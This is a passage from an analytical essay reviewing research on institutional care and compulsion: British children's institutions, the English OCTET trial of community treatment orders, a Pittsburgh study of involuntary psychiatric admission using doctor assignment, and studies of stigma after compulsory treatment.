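Roy King, Norma Raynes and Jack Tizard tested this in British children's institutions in the 1960s and published the results in a 1971 book, which the Therapeutic Care Journal's *Patterns of Residential Care* summarizes. They began with two hospitals, one of which was for children with learning disabilities, and two large children's homes made up of cottages. They gave each unit a low score if staff adapted to the children and a high score if staff ran it for the institution's convenience. The cottages scored between 0 and 6, and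 the hospital wards between 17 and 30. Most children on the wards were in bed by seven. Many owned nothing except a toothbrush, and staff gave the same clothes to different children after each wash. In the cottages, bedtimes ranged from 6:30 to 10, and children had their own clothes, toys and pocket money.

The cottages had fewer staff than the hospitals, so a simple staff shortage cannot explain the difference. But the hospital children were more disabled, and many were incontinent, which takes up a lot of staff time. King, Raynes and Tizard therefore studied 16 more establishments and looked only at children aged 5 to 16 who could walk and had severe learning disabilities. Hostels run by local councils still differed greatly from hospital wards, and neither the severity of the children's disabilities nor the size of the unit explained the difference.

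The official ratio of children to staff was also unrelated to how rigid a unit was, but the *effective* ratio, the number of children per staff member at the times when children needed them, was related. Units were less rigid if the same staff stayed with the children, or if the head could make everyday decisions. In the hospitals, ward heads did no shopping, had no petty cash, and spent time passing messages to people who could decide. Heads of the less rigid units talked to children one and a half times as much and were a third as likely to ignore them. *Better community residential services for the mentally handicapped* cites later work by Raynes and colleagues in which staff who felt involved in decisions talked to residents more, and more personally.

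These are associations among a small number of units. If each of the 16 establishments counts as one observation, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of the official ratio. Councils and hospitals may also have hired different kinds of people. Hostel staff more often had training in child care, while ward staff had trained as nurses.

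The St Petersburg homes support the conclusion that the organization of care matters as well as the number of staff. They had enough staff on paper, but their routines were rigid. Children in same-age groups all needed feeding at once, so caregivers were rushed at some times of day and idle at others. In the mixed-age groups, a caregiver could feed the infants while the older children played. Caregivers reported feeling less overworked, and Groark and McCall say the home kept up the new arrangements for at least five years on its normal budget.

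So a small staff does not necessarily lead to rigid routines, at least in children's homes. Researchers should therefore be able to find homes with equal staffing that give children different amounts of choice.

### What infants have to lose

The St Petersburg and Bucharest projects show how much harm neglect can do even where food and medicine are adequate, but they do not show that losing control is harmless for adults. Wherever an infant lives, adults decide when she eats and sleeps, so she has little autonomy to lose. Moving her from an institution to a foster family mostly means that different adults make her decisions and take better care of her. An adult who enters an institution can lose control over decisions she has made for decades.

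In the worked example with invented scores, better care raised the score of people without control from 30 to 74, and the children's gains suggest that the real effect of better care is also large. The children's studies can't show how much control would add to good care, because no infant runs her own life. The example gave people with both control and good care a score of 80, but the results in St Petersburg and Bucharest would fit 75 or 100 equally well.

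Even the harm of neglect may be different for adults. Groark, Groza and colleagues describe several studies in which long-term problems were much more common in children who had stayed in an institution past a certain age, about six months in the severely depriving Romanian institutions and about 18 months in the Russian ones. Children who first entered after the age of two may have had fewer such problems. An adult already has a language, a grown body and a history of relationships, so a year without affection may make her miserable but will not stunt her growth.

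Still, adults also need lasting relationships, so an institution that provided everything else would not be giving them good care. A custodian would have to provide such relationships or leave people room to have them with others. Whether an AI could provide them is a separate question.

Older children have some autonomy to lose. A twelve-year-old on one of the British hospital wards probably minded having to be in bed by seven. But King, Raynes and Tizard set out to describe how staff ran the wards, not to measure how the routines affected the children.

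## Psychiatric patients under longer or shorter compulsion with the same clinical contact

In St Petersburg, the children's care improved while adults went on making all the decisions. In a trial in England, by contrast, one group of psychiatric patients spent much longer under legal compulsion than the other, but both groups saw their clinicians about equally often. The patients were adults with *psychosis*, a severe form of mental illness that can involve hallucinations and fixed false beliefs.

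### Community treatment orders and leave from hospital

Hospitals in England and Wales can detain and treat some psychiatric patients against their will. Since November 2008, a psychiatrist has been able to discharge such a patient on a *community treatment order*, or CTO. Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013) describe how it works in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*. A second professional, usually a social worker, must agree to the order. It can require the patient to take medication, live at a certain address and attend regular assessments. It initially lasts up to six months, and clinicians can renew it for another six months and then for a year at a time. The psychiatrist or a tribunal can end it early.

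The older arrangement is *Section 17 leave* under the Mental Health Act. The patient goes home for hours, days or occasionally weeks, but the hospital keeps its legal power to detain her. Psychiatrists mainly use leave to check that a patient has recovered before making her a voluntary patient, who can refuse treatment.

Suppose a patient stops taking her tablets at home. Whether she is on a CTO or on leave, staff cannot medicate her there by force, but they can take her back to hospital and treat her without her consent. The legal comparison by Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion in mental health*, sets out the conditions for each. The psychiatrist can recall a patient on a CTO only if she needs hospital treatment and there is a risk of harm to her or someone else if she stays out. Recall lasts up to 72 hours, and the psychiatrist can then either send her home or revoke the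 order, which returns her to detention. The psychiatrist can order a patient on leave to return whenever it seems necessary for her health or safety or to protect others, and the hospital can keep her without a new legal process. Once she is a voluntary patient, clinicians would have to start a new involuntary admission.

Psychiatrists do use these powers. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (2016) followed 198 patients who had been on a CTO and found that psychiatrists had recalled 40% of them at least once. Of the recalls, 68% ended in renewed detention.

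### The OCTET trial

The Oxford Community Treatment Order Evaluation Trial (OCTET) took place just after community treatment orders (CTOs) became available. The government had introduced CTOs to stop patients from repeatedly relapsing and returning to hospital, so the trial's main outcome was readmission within a year. Burns and colleagues recruited 336 detained patients whose clinicians wanted to supervise them after discharge. The typical patient had been ill for 12 years and had about six previous psychiatric admissions.

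The trial randomly assigned patients to leave hospital either on a CTO or on a short period of Section 17 leave followed by voluntary care. One patient withdrew and two turned out to be ineligible, leaving 333 patients. The first three rows of the table give the median for each group.

| | CTO group (166) | Leave group (167) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of initial compulsory supervision outside hospital | 183 | 8 |
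| Days under any compulsion during the year | 255 | 102 |
| Contacts with services per month | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Returned to hospital within the year | 36% | 36% |
| Average symptom score (24 to 168, lower is better) | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Average functioning score (1 to 100, higher is better) | 39.0 | 39.7 |

The *relative risk* of readmission (the risk in the CTO group divided by the risk in the leave group) was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.33. The true effect of the longer compulsion could therefore be anything from a quarter fewer readmissions to a third more.

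The clinical scores are more precise. After adjustment, the interval for functioning ran from 2.9 points worse in the CTO group to 1.2 points better, and the interval for symptoms ran from 1.1 points worse to 3.3 points better. Both scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points. The extra compulsion therefore had no detectable clinical effect, and it is unlikely to have caused large harm on average.

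A benefit could still cancel out a harm and hide it. For example, an order that kept people on their medication might improve their health while making them miserable. There is little sign of such a benefit. Burns and colleagues report that the share of patients prescribed tablets was the same in each group after a year as at the start, 83% in the CTO group and 77% in the leave group. Long-acting injections became less common in both groups. However, prescriptions don't show how many people took their tablets.

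It is less certain that care was equal. Patients reported their own clinical contact, and the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.47 to 1.26, so average contact may have differed a good deal. In interviews, many psychiatrists said they were careful not to give CTO patients extra services, but families apparently did more for them. Simon, Mayer and colleagues (2020), in *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders (CTOs)*, valued unpaid family care at £6,138 per patient in the CTO group and £2,993 in the leave group. They priced every hour at the same average wage, so CTO patients received about twice as many hours. If patients welcomed this help, it may have offset some of the harm of compulsion.

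### Three and four years later

Burns, Yeeles and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of increased compulsion on readmission to hospital*, checked the medical records of 330 of the patients after three years. By then, 61% of the CTO group and 68% of the leave group had returned to hospital. The relative risk was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.03, so the CTO group's small advantage could easily be due to chance. Clinicians had also put 43% of the leave group on a CTO at some point, which weakened the contrast between the groups.

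Only 19 patients lost contact with mental health services for good, 12 from the CTO group and seven from the leave group. Patients' organizations had warned that compulsion would drive people away.

Among patients who returned to hospital during those three years, those who had ever been on a CTO averaged 2.5 readmissions, compared with 1.9 for those who had not. Compulsion may have caused some of this difference, but readmissions also led to CTOs, because clinicians usually put patients from the leave group on one after another involuntary admission.

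Vergunst, Rugkasa and colleagues interviewed 114 of the patients after four years for *Community treatment orders and social outcomes for patients with psychosis* (2017). The two original groups did not differ in social outcomes. Patients who had spent longer on a CTO had about as many social contacts as those who had spent less time on one, and reported about the same quality of life. Only a third of the original patients took part, so those on bad terms with the services may be missing.

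### Wellbeing and the feeling of coercion

Readmission is a poor measure of wellbeing because patients can be miserable at home or relieved to return to a ward. A symptom scale is better, but it could miss resentment in someone who is otherwise well.

Simon and colleagues had patients fill in questionnaires. One measured *capabilities*, what people are able to do and be in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The CTO group scored 2.1 points higher than the leave group at the start and 2.3 points higher after a year. Patients also rated their health from 0 to 100. The average rose from 66 to 68 in the CTO group and from 65 to 72 in the leave group, but the difference between the groups at the end was not statistically significant.

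These averages depend heavily on estimated answers, because only 67 of the 328 patients in this analysis had complete capability scores and only 136 had complete health ratings. A statistical model filled in the missing answers from facts such as age, diagnosis and time in hospital. The model had no data on whether a patient had refused an interview out of anger about their order. OCTET therefore provides much weaker evidence about wellbeing than about readmission, for which the records were complete.

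The researchers also measured *perceived coercion*, which is how far patients feel that others are forcing them. The CTO group was under compulsion for much longer but did not report feeling more coerced. After a year, its average score was 13.8, compared with 14.3 in the leave group, and the change since the start did not differ significantly between the groups.

The orders may have changed patients' legal status without much changing how controlled they felt, in which case OCTET could not show what happens to people who do feel more controlled. This seems more likely than the other interpretation, that patients tolerate compulsion well. Some patients told the researchers that the prospect of hospital was no different from before the CTO. All of them had recently been detained, and they knew that clinicians could detain them again if they relapsed.

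Voluntary patients can also be under pressure. Before England had community treatment orders (CTOs), Burns and colleagues surveyed 417 patients in community services. They found that 35% had at some point felt pressure to accept treatment because their housing, money, contact with their children or how the courts dealt with them depended on it. Conversely, legal compulsion need not feel very coercive. *Consumers' Perceptions of the Fairness and Effectiveness of Mandated Community Treatment* cites research in which even involuntary patients felt less coerced if staff respected them and let them express their preferences. This suggests that considerate staff can make patients feel less coerced without giving up any power.

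Patients' experience did differ in one small way. *Community treatment orders* (2015), which covers the trial's wider outcomes, reports a difference of about 1.2 points, on a scale from 4 to 20, in how effective patients considered the pressure on them. Opinions improved less in the CTO group. The researchers tested more than two dozen outcomes, so this difference could well be chance.

Small average differences can also hide very bad experiences. *‘Traumatic to Say the Least; It Still Affects Me’* (Lawn, Zirnsak and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Australian patients' views of community treatment orders, and the quotation in its title suggests lasting distress.

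### How much compulsion the trial varied

Everyone in OCTET started under compulsion, and many patients did not get the treatment they were randomly assigned. In the CTO group, 35 patients never went onto an order, while clinicians moved 40 patients in the leave group onto one. The law required that clinicians remain free to make such decisions after randomisation. Three months into the trial, about half of the leave group and about 85% of the CTO group were still under compulsion.

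We can estimate how much this weakened the test. The CTO group spent an average of 241 days under compulsion during the year and the leave group 135, a difference of 107 days. If harm grows in proportion to time under compulsion, a full year of it compared with none would have about 3.4 times the effect that the trial measured. The worst effect on functioning inside the confidence interval was a loss of 2.93 points, so for a full year it becomes

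$$2.93 \times \frac{365}{241.4 - 134.6} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

That is about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a serious harm. The same calculation for symptoms gives 3.7 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. OCTET therefore rules out a large average harm from 107 extra days of compulsion, but not from a year of compulsion compared with a year of freedom. If most of the harm comes from the first detention, both groups had already suffered it and the comparison would miss it. Stigma from having been a detained patient would also affect both groups.

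Burns and colleagues repeated the analysis without the patients who had switched and got similar results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the patients whom clinicians moved onto a CTO were probably not typical of the leave group, and removing them partly undoes the random assignment.

The trial also missed 91 of the 442 people the team assessed, because they refused to take part. People who hate compulsion may be especially likely to refuse a study run with the help of those compelling them, and they may be the people whom compulsion harms most. Clinicians also kept some patients out of the trial and put them on CTOs, particularly when families had strong preferences.

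Patients also lost control over only a narrow part of their lives. *What does being on a community treatment orders entail?* examined the conditions that clinicians imposed and found that these focused increasingly on medication and staying in contact. A patient on a CTO might have to accept an injection every few weeks, but she could still decide when to get up and whom to invite for dinner.

### The objection that both groups were under a mandate

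The Treatment Advocacy Center, an American organization, supports "assisted outpatient treatment", in which a judge orders a person with severe mental illness to follow a treatment plan outside hospital. Its paper *No Relevance to Assisted Outpatient Treatment (AOT) in the OCTET Study* (2016) argues that the trial compared two similar mandates and so could not show whether compulsion works better than voluntary care. It points out that the trial's researchers found it unclear which mandate was more restrictive.

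This is correct about the legal rules but not about most of the year that followed. Leave typically lasted eight days, and Burns and colleagues reply that it was a route to voluntary care, not an alternative form of long-term supervision. They add that the leave group's 102 days of total compulsion include later detentions and CTOs, not just leave. OCTET is best seen as a comparison of longer and shorter compulsion. It can show the effect of extra months, but it has no group that was free of compulsion throughout.

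The Center raises this objection because it believes compulsion helps patients, but the lack of a group free of compulsion makes harm just as hard to detect. The Center also objects to the sample, suggesting that the people who refused the trial were those most in need of compulsory treatment. They may equally have been those who would suffer most under it.

The psychiatrist David Curtis made a related criticism in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders* (2014). He argued that the trial enrolled patients who were unlikely to benefit and that their psychiatrists probably did not use the orders assertively. The recall figures were in line with national practice, which counts against the second point. The first point is harder to settle because nobody recorded how the trial's patients compared with everyone the same hospitals considered for a CTO.

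### The American trials

The objection about two mandates largely does not apply to two earlier trials in the United States, because they compared court-ordered treatment with voluntary care. Marvin Swartz and colleagues published the North Carolina trial in 1999, and Henry Steadman and colleagues published the New York trial in 2001. The North Carolina trial randomly assigned patients either to continue under an order after leaving hospital or to be released from it (Swartz, Wagner and colleagues, 2002, *The perceived coerciveness of involuntary outpatient commitment*).

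Burns and colleagues report that neither the North Carolina trial nor the New York trial found an overall effect on hospital outcomes. According to Simon and colleagues, neither found an effect on patients' ratings of their quality of life, a measure more relevant to the harm of lost autonomy. Both trials had weaknesses. The North Carolina trial lost 18% of its patients before the end, while the New York trial recruited fewer patients than planned, lost many of them and had trouble keeping to its assigned treatments.

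Both American trials also gave the two groups more intensive services than usual, and both groups improved. In England, where close follow-up was already standard, neither group improved. Burns and colleagues conclude that these patients need better services rather than coercion. That may be right, but patients were not randomly assigned to the better services, and people who have just been very ill often improve anyway.

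Supporters of compulsion emphasize a secondary analysis from North Carolina. Patients whose orders lasted more than six months, and who saw clinicians more than three times a month, had fewer readmissions than patients without orders. Patients with longer orders also reported a better quality of life at the end of the year. But the length of an order was not randomly assigned. As Burns and colleagues point out, clinicians may keep stable patients on an order because they credit the order for that stability. The Treatment Advocacy Center relies on this kind of evidence when it argues that six months is too short a test.

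American patients may have felt more coerced by the orders than English patients did. *Mental Health Court and Assisted Outpatient Treatment* cites research which found that people under longer orders felt more coerced, and that people under orders felt more coerced than voluntary outpatients but less than involuntary inpatients. It also cites a study that found no difference between people currently under an order and people who had left one or never had one. If the orders did make patients feel more coerced, their lack of effect on quality of life is modest evidence that a limited increase in coercion does not make people much less happy.

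Later reviews that combine many studies also found no reduction in readmissions. National Elf Service's *Compulsory Community Treatment does not reduce readmissions or length of stay* summarizes one that a British research unit carried out for a government-commissioned review of the Mental Health Act. Simon and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis suggesting that compulsory treatment may increase the use of community services. If so, patients under compulsion in ordinary practice often get more care as well as less freedom.

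## Involuntary hospital admission decided by the doctor on shift

Hospitals had already detained everyone in OCTET, so the trial compared longer with shorter compulsion. To measure the effect of detention itself, researchers need similar patients who were not detained, but they cannot ethically decide at random whether a possibly suicidal person goes home. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) instead relies on how patients are assigned to doctors in emergency departments in and around Pittsburgh, where the doctor who decides is usually whoever is free next.

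### Why comparing admitted and released patients fails

Doctors try to admit the people most at risk. Suppose 2% of the patients they admit would have died if released, compared with 1% of the patients they release, and admission halves the risk. Then 1% of each group dies, and comparing the two death rates would make admission look ineffective even though it saves lives.

The same selection can make admission look as if it causes suicide. *Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the suicide rate in the first three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital was about 100 times the global average. Much of that excess presumably comes from the crisis that led to admission. Statistical adjustment may not remove this selection, because a doctor may notice differences that the data may not record, such as that one patient intends to kill himself while another only thinks about it.

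In *Suicide Risk Among Hospitalized Versus Discharged Deliberate Self-Harm Patients*, Goldman-Mellor, Bhat and colleagues (2022) compared emergency patients in California who were admitted with those who went home. In one group, admitted patients had 5.8 more suicides per 1,000 than corresponding patients who went home. The researchers took their results as a sign that staff largely succeed in admitting the patients at highest risk, but they could not rule out that admission did harm.

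In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a simple comparison shows no significant difference between admitted and released patients in deaths by suicide or overdose, or in violent-crime charges. Admission may have no effect, or the doctors' selection of patients may hide one.

### A lottery between doctors

In Pennsylvania, a relative or neighbor who thinks someone is dangerous can phone a county official, who decides whether to send the person for evaluation. Police officers and doctors can send someone without the official's approval. At the emergency department, one doctor judges whether the patient is a danger to himself or others because of mental illness. If so, the hospital can hold him for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay to 20 days or longer.

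Patients wait on a list ordered by urgency, and a doctor who finishes one case takes the next. The evaluation must happen within two hours of arrival, which leaves little time to arrange for a particular doctor. Which doctor a patient gets strongly affects the chance of admission. Doctors at the 5th percentile of admission rates admitted 64% of the people they evaluated, and those at the 95th percentile admitted 93%.

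Hospitals sometimes send returning patients to a doctor who knows them, and children or elderly patients to a specialist. Emanuel and colleagues therefore kept only first evaluations of people aged 18 to 64, which left 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors from June 2014 to the end of 2023. They also compared patients only within the same hospital, month and time of day, in case doctors who admitted patients more readily worked more Saturday nights.

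Economists call this an *examiner design*, and have often used it to compare defendants who happened to get strict or lenient judges. Imagine that a lenient doctor and a strict one each evaluate 100 similar patients. The first admits 64 and the second 93. If the strict doctor would admit everyone the lenient one would, then the choice of doctor makes no difference to 71 patients in each hundred, and any difference in what later happens to the two groups comes from the other 29. The effect of admission on those 29 is

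$$\text{effect of admission} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome rates}}{\text{difference in admission rates}}$$

If the strict doctor's patients faced 0.75 more violent-crime charges per hundred, the effect would be 0.75 divided by 0.29, or about 2.6 percentage points.

The actual calculation uses all 424 doctors. It measures each doctor's strictness by how often that doctor admitted *other* patients, so that a patient's own case cannot affect the measure. When strictness rises by 10 percentage points, a patient's chance of admission rises by 8.3 points and the chance of a violent-crime charge within three months rises by 0.21 points. Dividing 0.21 by 8.3 gives an effect of admission of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points (2.6 using the unrounded figures).

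The result applies only to judgment-call cases, patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that these were about 43% of the people evaluated, although nobody can tell which individuals they were. They were more likely than the full group evaluated to be men and to have previous criminal charges. Among people with available medical records, they were less likely to have a serious mental illness.

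### Deaths and violent-crime charges

The table gives the results for judgment-call cases in the three months after evaluation. The intervals are approximate because they come from rounded standard errors.

| | Estimated rate if released | Change due to admission | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | +1.0 points | +0.2 to +1.8 |
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | +2.6 points | +0.4 to +4.8 |

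Admission therefore nearly doubled both of the risks it is meant to reduce. A year after evaluation, the estimated increases were larger, at 2.4 points for deaths and 3.3 for charges.

"Nearly doubled" is a rough description, because the rates in the first column are estimates too. Among all the patients doctors released, 0.4% died by suicide or overdose within three months and 1.0% were charged with a violent crime. Judgment-call cases may have been riskier than other released patients, but a threefold gap also suggests that their estimated rates are imprecise.

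The evidence that admission led to more violent-crime charges is fairly good, but the evidence that it led to more deaths is only suggestive. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, in *Leniency Designs* (2025), recommend a method called UJIVE, which avoids subtle biases that arise when a study has many decision-makers or many control variables, as this one does. When Emanuel and colleagues used UJIVE as a check, the effect on charges was 2.3 points and still statistically significant, but the effect on deaths fell to 0.6 points and was not significant. Two other checks also gave smaller, non-significant effects on deaths. One of them counted all deaths by suicide and overdose, whether or not the person had spent time in jail.

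### Objections to the method

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer calls for the paper's retraction. He points out that admitted patients had much higher rates of serious mental illness than released ones, which could explain their worse outcomes. That would be a strong objection to simply comparing the two groups, but the examiner design compares patients of strict doctors with patients of lenient ones. He also describes judgment-call cases as patients whose doctors disagreed, but only one doctor evaluated each patient.

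His doubts about the lottery itself are more relevant. A triage nurse might steer difficult patients to certain doctors, for example. In *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, Welle replies that the team checked for this. Patients' recorded characteristics strongly predicted whether a doctor admitted them, but taken together they did not predict how strict their doctor was. A previous violent-crime charge was slightly related to strictness, but among so many characteristics this could easily be chance, and the main analysis adjusts for it.

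The design also requires that doctors affect outcomes only by admitting or releasing people. deBoer objects that they also give advice and make referrals. This matters little for admitted patients, because a different team treats them on the ward and decides whether to ask for a longer stay. But a released patient may go home with only the emergency doctor's advice. If lenient doctors also give better advice to the people they release, admission will look more harmful than it is.

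*Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization* (Lavie, Lee and Jacobson, 2026) surveyed 246 American psychiatrists and trainees using written cases, and found that years of experience did not predict how readily they would admit someone. This slightly reduces the worry that strict and lenient doctors differ in skill. But in Allegheny County, psychiatrists admitted people less often than other doctors did, and doctors with under ten years' experience did so less often than more experienced ones.

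Another objection is that strict doctors may not admit everyone whom lenient doctors would, as the analysis assumes. deBoer suggests that one doctor may worry more about suicidal thoughts and another about aggression. Welle answers that doctors who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others. The correlations are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4, partly because each doctor evaluated only about 39 of these patients. More reassuringly, the results held up when the researchers measured strictness separately for patients with and without a reported suicide attempt.

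deBoer also considers the sample too small for such rare events. Welle's reply is that the results would not be statistically significant if it were. This overlooks the problem that affected the nursing-home experiments, where low power made significant results too large. The death rate among released patients amounts to only about 15 deaths, so the true effect on deaths may well be smaller than one point.

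### Other patients and other places

The results do not apply to people whom every doctor would admit, and admission may help some of them. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024; described in *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*) analyzed American veterans' records. Admission was associated with fewer suicide attempts over the next year among patients who had attempted suicide in the past day, but not among those who had attempted it two to seven days earlier or had only thought about it. The study relied on statistical adjustment, so confounding remains possible. Welle told Public Source, a Pittsburgh news organization, that abolishing involuntary commitment because of his findings "would be a tragic conclusion".

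The kind of patient who is a judgment call may also differ elsewhere. Doctors in the county admitted 78% of the people they evaluated, perhaps partly because in 2012 a man whom doctors had considered evaluating shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Where the admission rate is lower, doctors might all release many of Pittsburgh's judgment-call cases and disagree only about sicker people, who might benefit more from admission.

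A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, suspected that the results reflect one unusual local program. The reader also complained that the study neglected length of stay and found no significant effect for people referred by the police. The researchers agreed that effects almost certainly vary between programs. They replied that their data contain no release dates, and that there were too few police referrals to conclude confidently that admission had no effect on that group.

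Allegheny County DHS (2025), which employs Welle, accepted the findings and announced alternatives to hospital, including a home-like overnight service run by people who have been through mental health crises. The researchers presented the same main results at an economics conference in January 2026, according to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* (2026). Welle hopes to repeat the study in other places.

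*Stress Relief?* (Arnold, Richards and Whaley, 2026) found that crime, overdose deaths and suicides in the community did not fall in the short run after new psychiatric hospitals opened. This loosely fits the Pittsburgh results, but it is weak evidence about the effect of admission because many of the new hospitals' patients would otherwise have gone to a general hospital.

### Lost earnings and lost housing

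Emanuel and colleagues suspect that admission harmed people partly by disrupting their lives. More than half of those with employment records had held a job in the year before the evaluation. Patients can rarely phone their employer before going to the ward, and many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting.

In the quarter after the evaluation, admission lowered average earnings in judgment-call cases by an estimated $1,128. The paper reports this as a 19% fall, but that figure compares an average over everyone, with or without a job, to the earlier earnings of only those with jobs. Similar patients who went home earned an estimated $1,253, which would make the fall 90%. For the quarter of the evaluation itself, the estimates imply that admitted patients had negative earnings. Admission probably did reduce earnings, but the estimated amount is unreliable. People held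 for five days or less showed no significant loss.

Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, admission raised the share who used one in the first month by 1.5 percentage points, from about 1.2%. The increase is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The extra shelter stays are too few to explain 2.6 extra violent-crime charges per hundred people, but shelter records would miss anyone who lost their home and slept in a car or on a friend's sofa, as some may have done.

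The researchers also tested other explanations:

- Continuing treatment. Admission did not clearly increase later outpatient visits or prescription refills. The estimate for outpatient treatment was a rise of 2.8 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about 10 points fewer to 15 more.
- Lost drug tolerance. Someone who stops taking opioids in hospital may die after returning to the old dose. If this were the main cause, the extra deaths should cluster soon after discharge, but the estimated effect kept growing for several months. Lost tolerance would not explain the violent-crime charges either.
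- The evaluation itself. Being taken to hospital by the police might do damage even if a doctor then releases the person. County officials also differed in how readily they approved evaluations, so the researchers could use the same method again. They found no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter.

Disruption and lost autonomy are separate but connected causes of harm. A woman who could leave the ward, or just use a phone, might save her job, so part of her lost income reflects the instrumental value of control. But even if she had to stay on the ward, the hospital could call her employer and the county could pay her rent. A patient who willingly enters hospital with a broken hip may also lose her job.

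### Harms that detention brings together

The examiner design removes most of the selection bias in ordinary comparisons of patients, so it can estimate the total effect of custody in judgment-call cases. An admitted patient loses his freedom and may also lose wages, a home and the trust of the relative who reported him. He receives treatment that may help or harm him, on a ward that may be good or bad. A released patient avoids all of this and gets a referral to voluntary care. The extra charges and deaths could come from any of these differences, so the study cannot show how much of the harm came from lost autonomy.

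The quality of the hospital could explain much of the effect. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, Aftab argues that American psychiatric hospitals organize their buildings, monitoring and rules around avoiding liability, and would look very different if they were designed for patients' wellbeing. A frightening ward could harm even a willing patient. Comparing detained and voluntary patients on the same ward would hold the ward constant, but it would reintroduce selection bias, because people who ask for admission differ from people who refuse it.

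The study also reveals little about life during detention. Medicaid bills suggest that a typical stay lasts 12.5 days, so most patients were no longer detained for most of the three months. Like readmission in OCTET, deaths and criminal charges are poor measures of wellbeing.

Stigma may also have contributed, because admission means a doctor has officially judged the patient to be dangerous. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that relatives or housemates may then refuse to live with the patient, which would make the label a cause of the lost housing. The county's records cover wages, shelter stays and criminal charges, but not how patients felt about the label or how others treated them because of it.

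## Stigma after compulsory psychiatric treatment

A woman who spends 12 days on a locked ward regains her freedom when she leaves, but the label of former mental patient can last long after that. If the label lowers her wellbeing for years, a comparison of detained and released patients like the one in Pittsburgh will not separate that harm from the harm of lost autonomy.

### How a label can harm someone who is free

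In the 1980s, the American sociologist Bruce Link and his colleagues proposed *modified labeling theory* to explain how such labels do harm. People learn early in life that others see mental patients as, for example, dangerous or incompetent. This belief has little effect on most of them, because it is about somebody else. If a psychiatrist later admits one of them to hospital, the belief now applies to her. She expects employers and friends to look down on her, so she may hide her history, avoid people or stop applying for jobs. She can lose income, friends and confidence through these precautions even if nobody rejects her. Some earlier theorists had claimed that labels cause mental illness, but *Beyond case vignettes* quotes Link's more modest view that "labeling does not directly produce mental disorder".

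The theory also applies to voluntary patients, so stigma can do harm when no one is restricted, but it is harder to imagine restricting patients without stigmatizing them. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* defines stigma as a combination of labeling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination, all of which depend on power. Detention involves at least two of these, because a doctor labels the patient and the hospital separates her from everyone else.

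Link tested the effect of labels by comparing psychiatric patients with people who had similar symptoms but had never had treatment. The patients earned less and were more often out of work. Selection could still explain these differences, since people who get treatment may be sicker than a symptom questionnaire can detect.

Link's 1987 study dealt with this problem better. He asked people with and without a history of treatment how much they thought others devalue and discriminate against mental patients. Those who expected more rejection were more demoralized and more likely to be unemployed or to have lost income, but only among people who had been treated. If a gloomy outlook made people both expect rejection and feel demoralized, the association should have appeared in both groups. Some patients may still have expected rejection because they had already lost a job.

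Experiments with fictional people can assign the label of former psychiatric patient at random. In one, a history of psychiatric hospitalization had little effect on average on how willing readers were to associate with the person described. The history made readers who considered mental patients dangerous less willing and other readers more willing, so the two effects canceled out. The harm of the label may therefore depend heavily on the beliefs of the people a former patient meets.

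People may also react to symptoms more than to labels. *Mandated Treatment and Its Impact on Therapeutic Process and Outcome Factors* describes a Swiss survey of 2,207 people in which psychiatric symptoms put respondents off more than the use of psychiatric services did. Neighbors who avoid a woman because she shouts at night would do so even if she had never been in hospital. *Beyond case vignettes* calls the evidence on the size and nature of labeling effects inconclusive.

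### Shame and self-stigma after compulsory admission

Rüsch, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Emotional reactions to involuntary psychiatric hospitalization and stigma-related stress*, studied 186 people from four psychiatric hospitals in the canton of Zurich. All of them had had at least one compulsory admission in the previous two years, with a lifetime average of 3.7. On scales from 1 to 9, they rated their shame about the compulsory treatment at 5.0 on average and their self-contempt at 3.3.

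The participants also filled in questionnaires on three related ideas:

- *Stigma stress* is how much harm a person expects from prejudice minus how well she thinks she can cope with it. Scores run from −6 to +6.
- *Self-stigma* is believing the prejudice about oneself, as in "I am mentally ill, so I must be dangerous".
- *Empowerment* is a sense of power and control, together with optimism and a readiness to act.

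The average stigma stress score was −1.9, so the typical participant felt able to cope. Among people with similar values on the other measures, those whose stigma stress was one standard deviation higher had self-stigma half a standard deviation higher (a *standardized coefficient* of 0.50). The coefficients for shame and self-contempt were smaller, at 0.17 and 0.15. Psychological quality of life was worse in people with more self-stigma (−0.34) and better in people with more empowerment (0.43).

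The number of compulsory admissions predicted almost nothing. The table lists its coefficients before and after Rüsch and colleagues added the stigma-related measures and empowerment to the analysis.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stigma | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Empowerment | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Psychological quality of life | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Quality of social relationships | 0.06 | 0.10 |
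| Self-esteem | −0.03 | 0.03 |

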